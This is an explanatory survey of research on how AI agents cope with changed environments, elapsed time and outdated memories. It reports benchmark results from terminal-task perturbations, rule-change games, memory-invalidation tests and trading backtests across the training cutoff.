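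An agent without the note can fail because it never notices anything odd, or because it notices but does not find the cause. To distinguish these cases, GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and marked whether the agent recognized that something was unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and found a way around it. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 percent of runs and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5 percent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 percent for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 percent of its runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8 percent.

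Two attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at the same task illustrate the difference. The agent had to pack two log files into an archive, but a hidden setting added "raw/" to the start of each file name. In both attempts, the agent then failed to extract a file by its expected name and saw the unwanted prefix. In one, it suspected a setting, switched it off and rebuilt the archive, while in the other it ran the same command again and gave up.

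These labels are less reliable than the success rates because GPT-5.5 judged its own runs as well as other models'. It was also shown what the change was and whether each run had succeeded, although it was instructed not to infer the intermediate steps from the outcome.

Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent had to count the log lines that contained words such as "ERROR". The changed environment stored the same logs in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent. GPT-5.4-mini, usually the weaker model, inspected the file's bytes in one of its attempts and got the counts right. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit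 errors. A purchasing agent might notice that a supplier's website is down but miss that its prices no longer include tax.

Software can catch some of these problems for the agent. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies a method that checks and repairs a model's call to a tool after the tool's interface changes. The method covers only cases where the tool still does the same thing, so it would not help if a "quantity" field began to count boxes instead of pieces.

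### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training could make agents better at adapting. They trained copies of the small open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing terminal tasks. One copy trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Two others each trained on 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 tasks that AGNI had changed. The changed tasks were versions of the same 4,000 ordinary tasks for one copy and of different tasks for the other. The table shows success on Endless Terminals tasks that the models had not seen in training.

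| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Changed as a share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 20% |
| Half changed, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 49% |
| Half changed, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 49% |

The model's success rate on changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on original tasks both before and after ordinary training. The gap between the two rates widened from 29.2 to 45.8 points because success on the original tasks rose, so the wider gap does not show that the model became worse at adapting.

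Including changed environments in training narrowed the gap from 45.8 to 28.6 points. The model now succeeded on changed tasks nearly four times as often as before any training, and about half as often as on original tasks. The gap alone does not reflect this improvement, because it was almost the same before training. The gap for the larger Qwen3-14B also widened under ordinary training, to 41 points, but was 32 points after training that included changed tasks.

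The ECHO training method also teaches the model to predict the terminal's output. Training with it on only ordinary tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 68.7 percent on the original tasks and 26.3 percent on changed ones. Learning what commands do may therefore help an agent adapt when a command's behavior changes, although the success rate was still 42.4 points lower on the changed tasks.

The researchers also tried to teach the steps of adaptation directly by having the model label each command by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Including these labels in training raised success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 37.9 percent. When the researchers added a reward for trying new fixes after diagnosing a failure, the model labelled far more of its commands as diagnosis or revision after a failure, but it did not get better at adapting. The share of commands that failed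 rose from 17 to 41 percent, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 percent.

All the changed environments used in training and testing came from AGNI, so the models may have learned to handle the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to generate. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, training on changed environments raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on changed tasks only from 2.7 to at most 5.0 percent.

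### What a matched pair isolates, and how many tasks it takes

The original and changed versions of a task are a matched pair with the same instruction, automatic tests and agent, so a consistent difference in success must come from the change. If the researchers had compared one set of tasks on old software with another set on new software, the second set might have been harder.

But a change can lower success by making the agent's expectations wrong or by adding work that any agent would have to do. Telling the agent that the directory is read-only helps separate these effects, since the agent still has to restore its write permission. A stronger control, which Singh and colleagues did not run, would be to test an agent trained on computers where /workspace is usually read-only. If that agent did well in the changed environment and made mistakes in the original one, wrong expectations would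 explain the other agents' lower success better than the extra work would.

Chance also matters, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating in advance whether an experiment has enough tasks to detect the effect of interest. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success from 80 to 65 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each condition has its own independent sample of tasks, and the agent attempts each task once, the number of tasks needed per condition is

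(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 135

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection (power). The second bracket adds the variances of a single result in the two conditions, and 0.15 is the fall in success. Because the formula squares the fall, smaller effects need many more tasks. Detecting a fall from 80 to 72.5 percent would take about 500 tasks per condition.

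Matched pairs usually require fewer tasks, because a task that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. If an agent solves 20 percent of tasks only in the original environment and 5 percent only in the changed one, success falls by 15 points, and about 80 pairs are enough to detect the drop.

Averaging over many attempts at each task also helps, because it removes much of the variation between attempts. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this variation is typically larger than the variation due to which questions are in the test. However, Miller warns against counting five attempts at one task as one attempt at each of five tasks. Related tasks raise the same problem. In one reading test with groups of questions about the same passage, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. AGNI can produce up to eight changed versions of a single task,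 so its pairs may not all be independent.

By these standards, the mean gaps of 16 to 31 points in the AGNI experiments are too large to be sampling error. The smallest individual gap, GPT-5.5's 9 points on the 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2, is less certain.

### Rules that change while the agent works

In AGNI's tasks, the change is in place before the agent starts, and the rules then stay fixed. An agent could fail such a task even if it correctly assumed that nothing would change while it worked. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hidden rules that change partway through.

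Each of the benchmark's 256 episodes gives the agent a job, such as scheduling production in a factory. Each case is described by eight numbers, and the agent responds with one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. Only three of the numbers affect how much each action earns, and the agent has to discover which ones and in what direction. An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see what each action would earn in them.

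After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a new number replaces one of the three that matter, and another starts to count in the opposite direction. The agent is not told about the change, but it can notice that its earnings have fallen or that a repeated test case gives a different result. Its test results and past earnings stay in context, while the benchmark removes the old cases and the actions the agent chose.

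The table gives each model's score, where 0 is equivalent to choosing at random and 100 means always choosing the best action. The last column shows how accurately the agent identified what had changed, on a scale from 0 to 100, based on its descriptions of the rule just before the change and at the end.

| Model | Score with a rule change | Score without one | Identifying the change |
|---|---|---|---|
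| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | Not tested | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

The control scores, from episodes without a change, show that the weakest models failed mainly because they never learned the first rule. Removing the change raised the scores of the seven models tested both ways by only 5.3 points on average, but this average covers whole episodes, including the batches before the change. In the first batch after the change, the six models that had learned something lost 26.9 points on average. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

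GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same whether or not the rule changed. It used 99 test cases per episode with a change and 57 without, so the extra testing may have kept its score from falling.

Testing was useful only if the agent drew the right conclusion from it. In one episode, falling output on a production line called for stronger action before the change, and rising output called for it afterward. GPT-6 Sol ran two test cases that differed only in this trend, and the results indicated that the direction had reversed. It still chose the strongest action, the worst of the four choices, for an order on a line with sharply falling output. At the end of the episode, it correctly named the number that had become relevant but gave the old direction for the trend. Across all models, the descriptions before and after the change were identical in 36.3 percent of episodes.

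Forcing agents to run test cases before every batch did not raise their average score. Leaving the old cases and actions in context raised the average by 10.3 points, but Qwen3.8-27B's score fell by 3.9 points. That model almost stopped repeating earlier test cases, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on outdated evidence.

AdaExploreBench's instructions include a warning that the rule "may or may not change" and advice to consider a change if earnings drop markedly, so these failures are not simply due to an unquestioned assumption that the rule is fixed. Because agents receive this warning, the benchmark cannot show what they assume without one, but it shows that a general warning is not enough to make them adapt well. It also measures recovery after a change, as Run and Ding recommend.

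A simpler test gives language models and people a card-sorting task in which they have to discover a matching rule that later changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that all but one of the models made more perseverative errors (sticking with a rule that no longer works) than other errors, while people made fewer. This is a difference in the mix of errors, and the models performed very well overall.

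*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines changing rules with noise and a limited view. The agent must collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door within a step limit, such as 200. It sees only the 25 squares around it, some of them incorrectly, and its moves sometimes fail. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable its actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square. Dangerous squares spread, and every 100 steps the agent's movement or senses can get worse. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model won on each size of grid.

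| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are weak evidence about adaptation to change. The main experiment had no version with fixed rules, so the losses could come from the noise, the limited view or the difficulty of the game. The four better models won their 6 × 6 games in 23 to 43 steps on average, so many of these wins probably involved only one change of weather and no decline in the agent's own abilities. The instructions also included a warning that the world might change.

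Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one difficulty at a time in separate tests, but with only five games per setting. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. Being moved may have helped it explore, or the result may be luck. Even with 50 games per condition, an experiment can reliably detect a fall from a 50 percent success rate only if the fall is about 26 percentage points or more.

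### A broken sandbox is not a later year

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence about outdated planning is that they do not reproduce the passage of time. Over a year, most changes in the world do not affect a given task, and many of the others come with release notes, new documentation or helpful error messages. AGNI's changes come with no explanation, and some look more like faults than updates. In one task, a substitute for the standard nohup command will not start a server, although the real command is still on the computer.

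Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each change was in practice, and 72 percent of the changes scored at least 4 out of 5. But GPT-5.5 had also generated the changes, and a plausible fault does not necessarily become more common over time.

The experiments also do not depend on what the agent thinks the date is. An agent that knows it is December 2026 has no more reason to expect a read-only directory than one that thinks it is 2023. Both will try to save their reports in /workspace because that has usually worked. The tests therefore show that agents rely on learned expectations about their environment, but not that they believe no time has passed. An agent that handled every AGNI task perfectly could still plan with outdated prices.

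Still, the passage of time breaks some expectations in much the same way. Singh and colleagues mention a Python proposal, adopted for version 3.15, that makes UTF-8 the default text encoding. A program that relied on the old default could misread a file, as the search did in the logs task. A later year may be harder to handle than AGNI's tasks because many things will have changed at once and the evidence may take months to arrive, while a terminal agent often sees an error within seconds.

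Some researchers use real software updates instead of artificial changes. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) runs the same tasks, with the same files and automatic tests, on different releases of an application. *SKILL.nb* (2026) starts with GitLab 15.7, a system for managing software projects, and uses the official upgrade procedure to produce copies running versions 16.11 and 18.9 with the same data. The developers made these changes for their own reasons, not to defeat an agent. But a new release may be easier or harder to use for everyone, including an agent that knows it well.

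*Experience Rot* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing agents on the same version of a tool. Some agents have experience with that version and others with an earlier one, so any consistent difference between them comes from the experience. To test expectations from training in the same way, researchers would need to give the same tasks on the same current software to two models that differ only in how recent their training data are.

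## Experiments on elapsed time and outdated memory

An agent with recent training data can still plan with old information, because its observations can become outdated while it works. If a purchasing agent reads a price at 9 a.m. and places the order at 4 p.m., the price is seven hours old. If it takes the price from notes saved in an earlier session, the price may be months old.

### How observations age during a task

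*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that agents often took more than ten minutes on coding tasks and could take several hours on research tasks, with about 90 percent of the research time spent running experiments. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) notes that a language model observes only tokens (words or parts of words). The model therefore has no record of how long it waited unless the software writes the time into the context.

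Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give a formula for how observations lose their value. Suppose that a fact changes at a constant rate λ. The agent checks it, makes a decision after a time F, and acts on the decision after a further time G. The chance that the fact still holds when the agent acts is

e^(−λF) × e^(−λG)

Checking a fact just before the decision reduces F to zero, but it cannot raise the chance that the fact still holds at the time of action above e^(−λG), which Merimi and colleagues call the *freshness ceiling*. For example, suppose a supplier changes its price every 100 days on average, and the agent uses a ten-day-old price to plan an order it will place in 30 days. The price has a 67 percent chance of still holding on the day of the order. A fresh price would raise this only to 74 percent. If the order depends on five such facts that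 change independently, the chance that all of them still hold is 22 percent, even with fresh data.

The agent therefore has to check again after deciding. If it will use a fact only once, the best time is just before it does so. If it relies on the fact continuously, it has to balance the cost of checking against the cost of being out of date. Let each check cost c, and let each hour of using an outdated value cost L. With a check every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. If changes are rare, the outdated value costs about λLT/2 per hour, because a change goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The total is lowest when

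T = √(2c / (λL))

If checking a fact costs 10 cents, the fact changes once every 100 hours, and an outdated value costs $5 an hour, the agent should check every two hours. If the fact changes 100 times as often, the agent should check every 12 minutes.

In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out that many agents work as if their environment changed only when they act on it. They tested agents on 100 tasks that require waiting, using simulated web applications such as an email inbox or a stock-trading site. One task is to apply for a job as soon as a suitable one is advertised. When the tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 percent of them using a command that pauses for a fixed time. It completed 69 percent using a command that waits until the page meets a condition, at about a tenth of the cost ($0.48 instead of $4.65).

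Newer agents also have trouble with timing. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in a simulated home, where conditions change while the agent reasons. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on ten tasks, and Codex met them on eight with Astra and eight with Sol. With so few tasks, this difference is only weak evidence that Claude Code handles timing better.

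### Whether agents check again when enough time has passed

To choose a sensible interval, an agent has to know how much time has passed and how quickly the information goes out of date. Cheng and colleagues, who called agents "temporally blind", tested this with a data set named TicToc. Its 76 scenarios involve information ranging from an airline's baggage rules, which hardly change, to stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the old result could answer.

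The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, varying only the time before the last question. For stock prices, the gap was about three seconds, three minutes or three hours. For baggage rules, it was about three minutes, three days or three months. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call its tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

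The main score averages the rate at which a model calls the tool when people think it should and the rate at which it refrains when they think it should not. Choosing at random would score 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55 percent. Low scores are expected in this condition because the three versions of a conversation look identical. But even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent.

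Timestamps made most models call the tool more often, including when people thought the call was unnecessary. The models also called it more often in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed. They may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of elapsed time.

Difficulty with subtracting dates does not explain the low scores, because stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", raised them by at most four percentage points. Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning traces, so they seem mostly not to have used the timestamps.

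Cheng and colleagues then tried to improve the models' choices. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few other models. Training on the human preferences produced large gains in five small open models, even on scenarios outside the training data. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test measures agreement with people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. For example, an agent that looks up baggage rules again after three days wastes a little effort but is not relying on outdated information.

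### Advice about an appointment that has passed

An agent can draw some conclusions from elapsed time without judging how quickly things change. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who books a health check for May 6. The agent's notes include instructions to fast beforehand, bring certain documents and rest early. On June 5, the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The date of the health check has passed, so the agent should not tell the user to prepare for it. The agent also should not assume that the check took place, because nothing in its notes confirms this.

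The researchers collected 940 responses from five models to conversations of this kind. In the basic condition, the agent could find out the date only by calling a clock tool. Other conditions supplied more information. The table compares matched responses given 30 or 120 days after the event.

| Information supplied | Event treated as upcoming with only the clock tool | Event treated as upcoming with this information |
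|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| Result of a clock call, inserted before the agent responds | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Note with both dates and whether the event has passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

Four of the five models usually called the clock when they needed it, but two of them usually still treated the past event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 20 of 24 responses after calling the clock, and Qwen3.5-397B in 19 of 23. The model hy3 made this mistake in 3 of 24 responses, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the event had passed and was almost always wrong.

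The first four models also show their reasoning. In 342 of the 346 responses where they had the current date, they wrote in their reasoning that the event had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 answers treated it as upcoming, including 116 where the reasoning contradicted the answer. In the health-check example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that May 6 had passed, then told the user to copy down the May 6 details and try again tomorrow.

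In Su and colleagues' data, the models almost always described the relation between the two dates correctly in their reasoning. This suggests that working out the relation is not the main difficulty, although the paper concludes that it is. The note that eliminated the error therefore gave the models little new information. It probably helped by making the relation harder to overlook when they wrote the answer.

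The note did not solve every problem. Of the 189 responses that followed it, 102 suggested that the event had been completed, although this count includes hedged statements. When the researchers inserted the clock result, the models mistakenly treated the event as upcoming more often after a longer gap, in 30 of 93 responses after 120 days compared with 18 of 93 after 30 days.

The experiment may overstate how often this happens in practice. The notes included an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day, and the user asked about tonight, so the agent could easily answer by copying the old plan. The conversations were artificial and all in Chinese. Language models scored the answers, but two of them agreed on 366 of 379 judgments about whether an answer treated the event as upcoming.

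### Not knowing the time and not acting on it

An agent that gives fasting advice in June may not know that it is June. It may know the date but fail to work out that May 6 has passed. Or it may work this out and repeat the old plan anyway. The user sees the same bad advice in each case, so researchers have to examine more than the answer to tell which failure occurred.

Giving an agent the time tests whether it made a mistake because it lacked that information. If it still makes the mistake, as many agents did in TicToc, something else must be wrong. TicToc cannot show whether an agent ignored the timestamp or misjudged how long the information stays valid. Su and colleagues can locate the error more precisely because they recorded whether the agent called the clock, whether its reasoning drew the right conclusion, and whether its answer followed from that conclusion. They also supplied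 the conclusion directly, much as the AGNI experiments told terminal agents about a changed directory. One weakness of their method is that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

A similar test could find where a purchasing agent goes wrong with an old price quote. Experimenters would ask one copy of the agent for the date, another how old the quote is, and a third whether such quotes usually stay valid that long. A fourth copy would place the order. Separate copies are necessary because asking about the quote's age could prompt the agent to check whether the quote is still valid. If the first three answers are right and the order still uses the old price, the agent has the relevant knowledge but does not act on it.

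### Memories that a later event invalidates

An agent's memory can also become outdated because of something the agent learns later. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. In one scenario, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a leg broken while playing basketball. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but the agent should infer it. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and tested three abilities separately:

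- *Noticing that a belief is outdated.* The agent has to say whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Rejecting a question that presupposes the belief.* Someone asks for a bicycle maintenance plan on the grounds that the user rides every day.
- *Acting on the new state.* The user asks for a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bicycle or the injury.

In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, including the cycling example, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. The table averages the scores for the two kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMEM are programs that manage an agent's memories.

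| System | Notices | Rejects | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The models without a memory program had both statements in their context, so they did not fail for lack of information. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized an outdated belief when asked about it, but rarely objected when a question was based on that belief. Almost every system had more difficulty with changes that affected another part of the user's life.

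The very low scores for rejecting a question may exaggerate the problem. Someone with a broken leg could still want a maintenance plan for their bicycle, and a model that writes one is doing what the user asked. Some of the expected inferences are debatable too. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during dry heat. The agent is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday. Human experts did review all the scenarios, and the language model that scored the answers agreed with people 95.8 percent of the time.

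LightMem's records show that storing new information is not enough. LightMem retrieved the new statement for 77.5 percent of the questions that tested whether the agent noticed a conflict and rejected an outdated premise. Even when it did, the agent failed to notice the conflict 56.1 percent of the time and failed to reject the premise 99.0 percent of the time. When LightMem stored a new statement, it found the old one in 60.5 percent of cases but marked only 3.3 percent of those old memories for updating, so most outdated memories remained alongside the new ones.

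Chao and colleagues' CUPMEM deals with the conflict as soon as the new statement arrives. A language model searches for older memories that the statement could affect, including ones about other parts of the user's life. It then keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unresolved. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. GPT-4o mini improved least at acting on the new state, where it still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory program. CUPMEM relies on a fixed list of topics and costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with about $0.02 for LightMem. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that a change to one can invalidate all those that depend on it, while old facts remain available for questions about the past.

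*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that agents relied substantially on invalidated memories, and that standard accuracy scores did not reveal this.

### Decisions that go out of date before the agent acts

A decision can also go out of date even if every fact behind it was correct when the agent made it. Merimi and colleagues describe an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces substation work that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The announcement does not name the restaurant, so the assistant has to recognize that the outage affects the dinner while there is still time to change the plan.

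Their remedy is a *decision ledger*, a record of each pending decision with its deadline, the evidence for it and relevant background facts. When news arrives, a search program attaches it to the three decisions that match it best. Shortly before the deadline, a language model reads the news and either keeps the decision or switches to an alternative.

The hardest test had 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. The table shows how many of the important notices reached the right decision and how often each model ended with the right choice.

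| News that reaches each decision | Important notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Matches to the decision's text | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Matches to the text and all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Matches to the text and a list of events to watch for | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
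| All news | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Only news about the decision, selected by the researchers | 100% | 99.2% | 70.3% | 59.4% |

The 50 percent in the first row follows from the experiment's design, so it isn't evidence about the models. Without news, the models keep every decision, which is correct for half of the decisions. When each decision was made, Claude wrote a list of events to watch for. For a November delivery, the list might include a port closure or the supplier's bankruptcy.

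Once an important notice arrived, the models switched at least 90 percent of the time, but the weaker ones also switched when they should not have. When given only news about the decision, Claude kept all 64 decisions that should have stood, while Qwen3-235B kept 40.6 percent and Ministral 8B kept 18.8 percent. Both weaker models reacted to bad news without checking when it applied, and abandoned every decision where the disruption would end before the planned activity began. An agent can therefore err by assuming that too much has changed as well as too little.

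In another test of 75 decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol was right every time, even when it received all the news. Qwen3-235B was right 85.3 percent of the time when it received news that matched the decision's text. A simple rule that removed news of disruptions that started after the activity raised this to 92.0 percent, but the improvement could be due to chance. All the news in these tests was fictional and trustworthy, and the ledger contained the background facts needed to connect it to the decisions. Real news would be harder to match, and some of it would be false.

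### Expiry rules for memories

If an agent cannot check every memory before using it, it can at least give less weight to those likely to be out of date. Reducing the weight of all memories at the same rate works badly, because a meeting room may be out of date by the afternoon while a person's profession may stay the same for years. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, therefore give each memory its own rate. A memory's value after t days is

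V × e^(−πt/τ)

where V is its initial value, τ is how long it should stay useful, and π is between 0 and 1 and is higher for information that goes out of date quickly. If τ is 10 days, a memory with π = 0.9 keeps 17 percent of its value after 20 days, while one with π = 0.05 keeps 90 percent. A language model estimates π and τ when it stores the memory. The method did better than its competitors on questions about sequences of events, but worse on fact-consolidation tasks, in which a later fact explicitly contradicts an earlier one.

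*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) combines gradual decay with definite rules under which a new value replaces the old one, an appointment expires after its date, and a cancelled plan no longer counts. On questions about expired arrangements, their system retrieved suitable memories 88 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for Mem0, a widely used memory program.

Most of the gain in correct retrieval came from the definite rules. When Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories that set different decay rates, and the features that depended on them, the share of correct retrievals did not change significantly, but the share of questions that led to invented answers rose from 12.0 to 24.2 percent. With the full system, a language model answered only 31.2 percent of all questions correctly and declined to answer 42.1 percent. With Mem0, it answered 18.6 percent correctly. On a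 test from another research group, the system did slightly better without its expiry and replacement rules, mainly because the replacement rule sometimes removed the current value.

Replacement works well when the program can reliably tell that two facts are versions of the same thing. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested this with software changes, such as new settings and component versions. When the agent had to answer, it gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time with ordinary retrieval. Removing replaced facts from the store before the search reduced this to between 0 and 3 percent. Variants that relied on similar wording to decide whether one fact replaced another still produced the old value 25 to 60 percent of the time.

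A replacement rule cannot help when the agent never learns of a change. If a supplier raises its price without notice, the old price remains the latest one in memory. An expiry date on that price could at least prompt the agent to ask for a new quote.

### Elapsed time as a separate input

Expiry rules need a reliable clock, and a timestamp in the prompt can be missing, buried in a long text or contradicted by a user. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, tried giving a model the elapsed time outside its text. Their program converts the number of seconds into 31 values. A small trained component uses these to adjust the model's activations, h, at many points in the network:

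h′ = h + α(γh + β)

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α controls the size of the adjustment. The researchers froze the original weights of the model, Qwen2.5-3B, but also trained a small set of additional weights for choosing actions.

In each task, the text gives a rule, for example that a stored result is valid for one hour, and the model chooses among four actions, such as reusing the result or refreshing it. With the correct elapsed time, the model's accuracy was 93.1 percent. Setting the time to zero reduced accuracy to 55.1 percent, and substituting the time from another example reduced it to 33.2 percent. When the substituted time called for a different action and that action was available, the model chose it in about 90 percent of cases. This is strong evidence that the model used the time it was given.

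Writing the time in the prompt worked even better, with 98.9 percent accuracy, when the researchers trained the model to use it. Without training, the model scored about 37 percent with or without a written timestamp. The model therefore needed training to use the time, even when it received the time as a separate input. During training, it saw rules about usage quotas only in combination with other rules, and its accuracy was 50.7 percent when it faced them alone. Ordinary code that compares the elapsed time with the stated limits gets all of these tasks right. But someone has to supply those limits, and an agent often does not know the limit for a supplier's prices or delivery times.

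## Comparing performance before and after the training period

Researchers can test a language model on real changes instead of invented ones by giving it similar tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff and checking whether it does worse on the later ones. They don't have to decide what to change, but many things differ between 2021 and 2024, so they have less control than with an AGNI task, which differs from its original in one known way.

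### Two explanations for a fall in performance

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a model whose training data end in December 2023. Experimenters replay past markets week by week and let the agent place orders. Compared with a simple ordering rule, it saves 12 percent in 2022 but 4 percent in 2025. The agent may be planning as if the market still behaved as it did in the training data. Or the training data may have included the 2022 jump in steel prices, so the agent stocked up just before it. In that case, knowing about the jump inflated the 2022 savings, and 4 percent may be all the agent could ever save without such knowledge.

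Finance researchers call this use of later information *look-ahead bias*. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that a model's forecasts of past events mix reasoning with recall, and their accuracy does not show how much each contributes. Testing only on events after the training cutoff rules out recall, but the available periods are short, so a real effect is easy to miss. The later period may also have been harder to forecast.

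One way to allow for some years being harder to predict is to test two models with different training cutoffs on the same period. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) does this with GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. But a newer model's training data include more outcomes and more recent information about how the world works. Separating these two advantages requires three test periods. The table assumes that one model's training data end in December 2021 and the other's in December 2023.

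| Test period | Whose training data include the outcomes? | What could explain a better score for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Both models' | Greater general ability |
| 2023 | Only the newer model's | Ability, fresher knowledge or memorised outcomes |
| 2025 | Neither model's | Ability or fresher knowledge |

If the newer model leads by 2 points in 2021, 10 in 2023 and 5 in 2025, then about 3 points of its 2023 lead come from fresher knowledge and 5 from memorised outcomes. This calculation assumes that the advantages add up and that fresher knowledge helps as much in 2025 as in 2023. The 2025 comparison is the most useful for studying outdated planning, because memorised outcomes cannot affect it.

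### Trading agents

Trading is convenient for such tests because researchers can replay past prices and calculate what an agent would have earned. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading agents that all ran on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They chose two half-years in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.79 percent in 2021 and 13.35 percent in 2024. In the later period, the agents' total returns were 50 to 72 percent lower, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51 to 62 percent lower. The paper's introduction describes returns collapsing to "a statistical zero", but in its results the agents still earned 28 to 50 percent of their earlier returns.

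Two periods in which the market rose by the same amount are not necessarily equally hard to trade, since different stocks may have risen and at different times. The researchers therefore looked for direct evidence of memorisation. They asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about stock prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85 percent on prices to 93 percent on the effects of events. This shows that the models could recall the outcomes, but not that the agents used that knowledge when trading.

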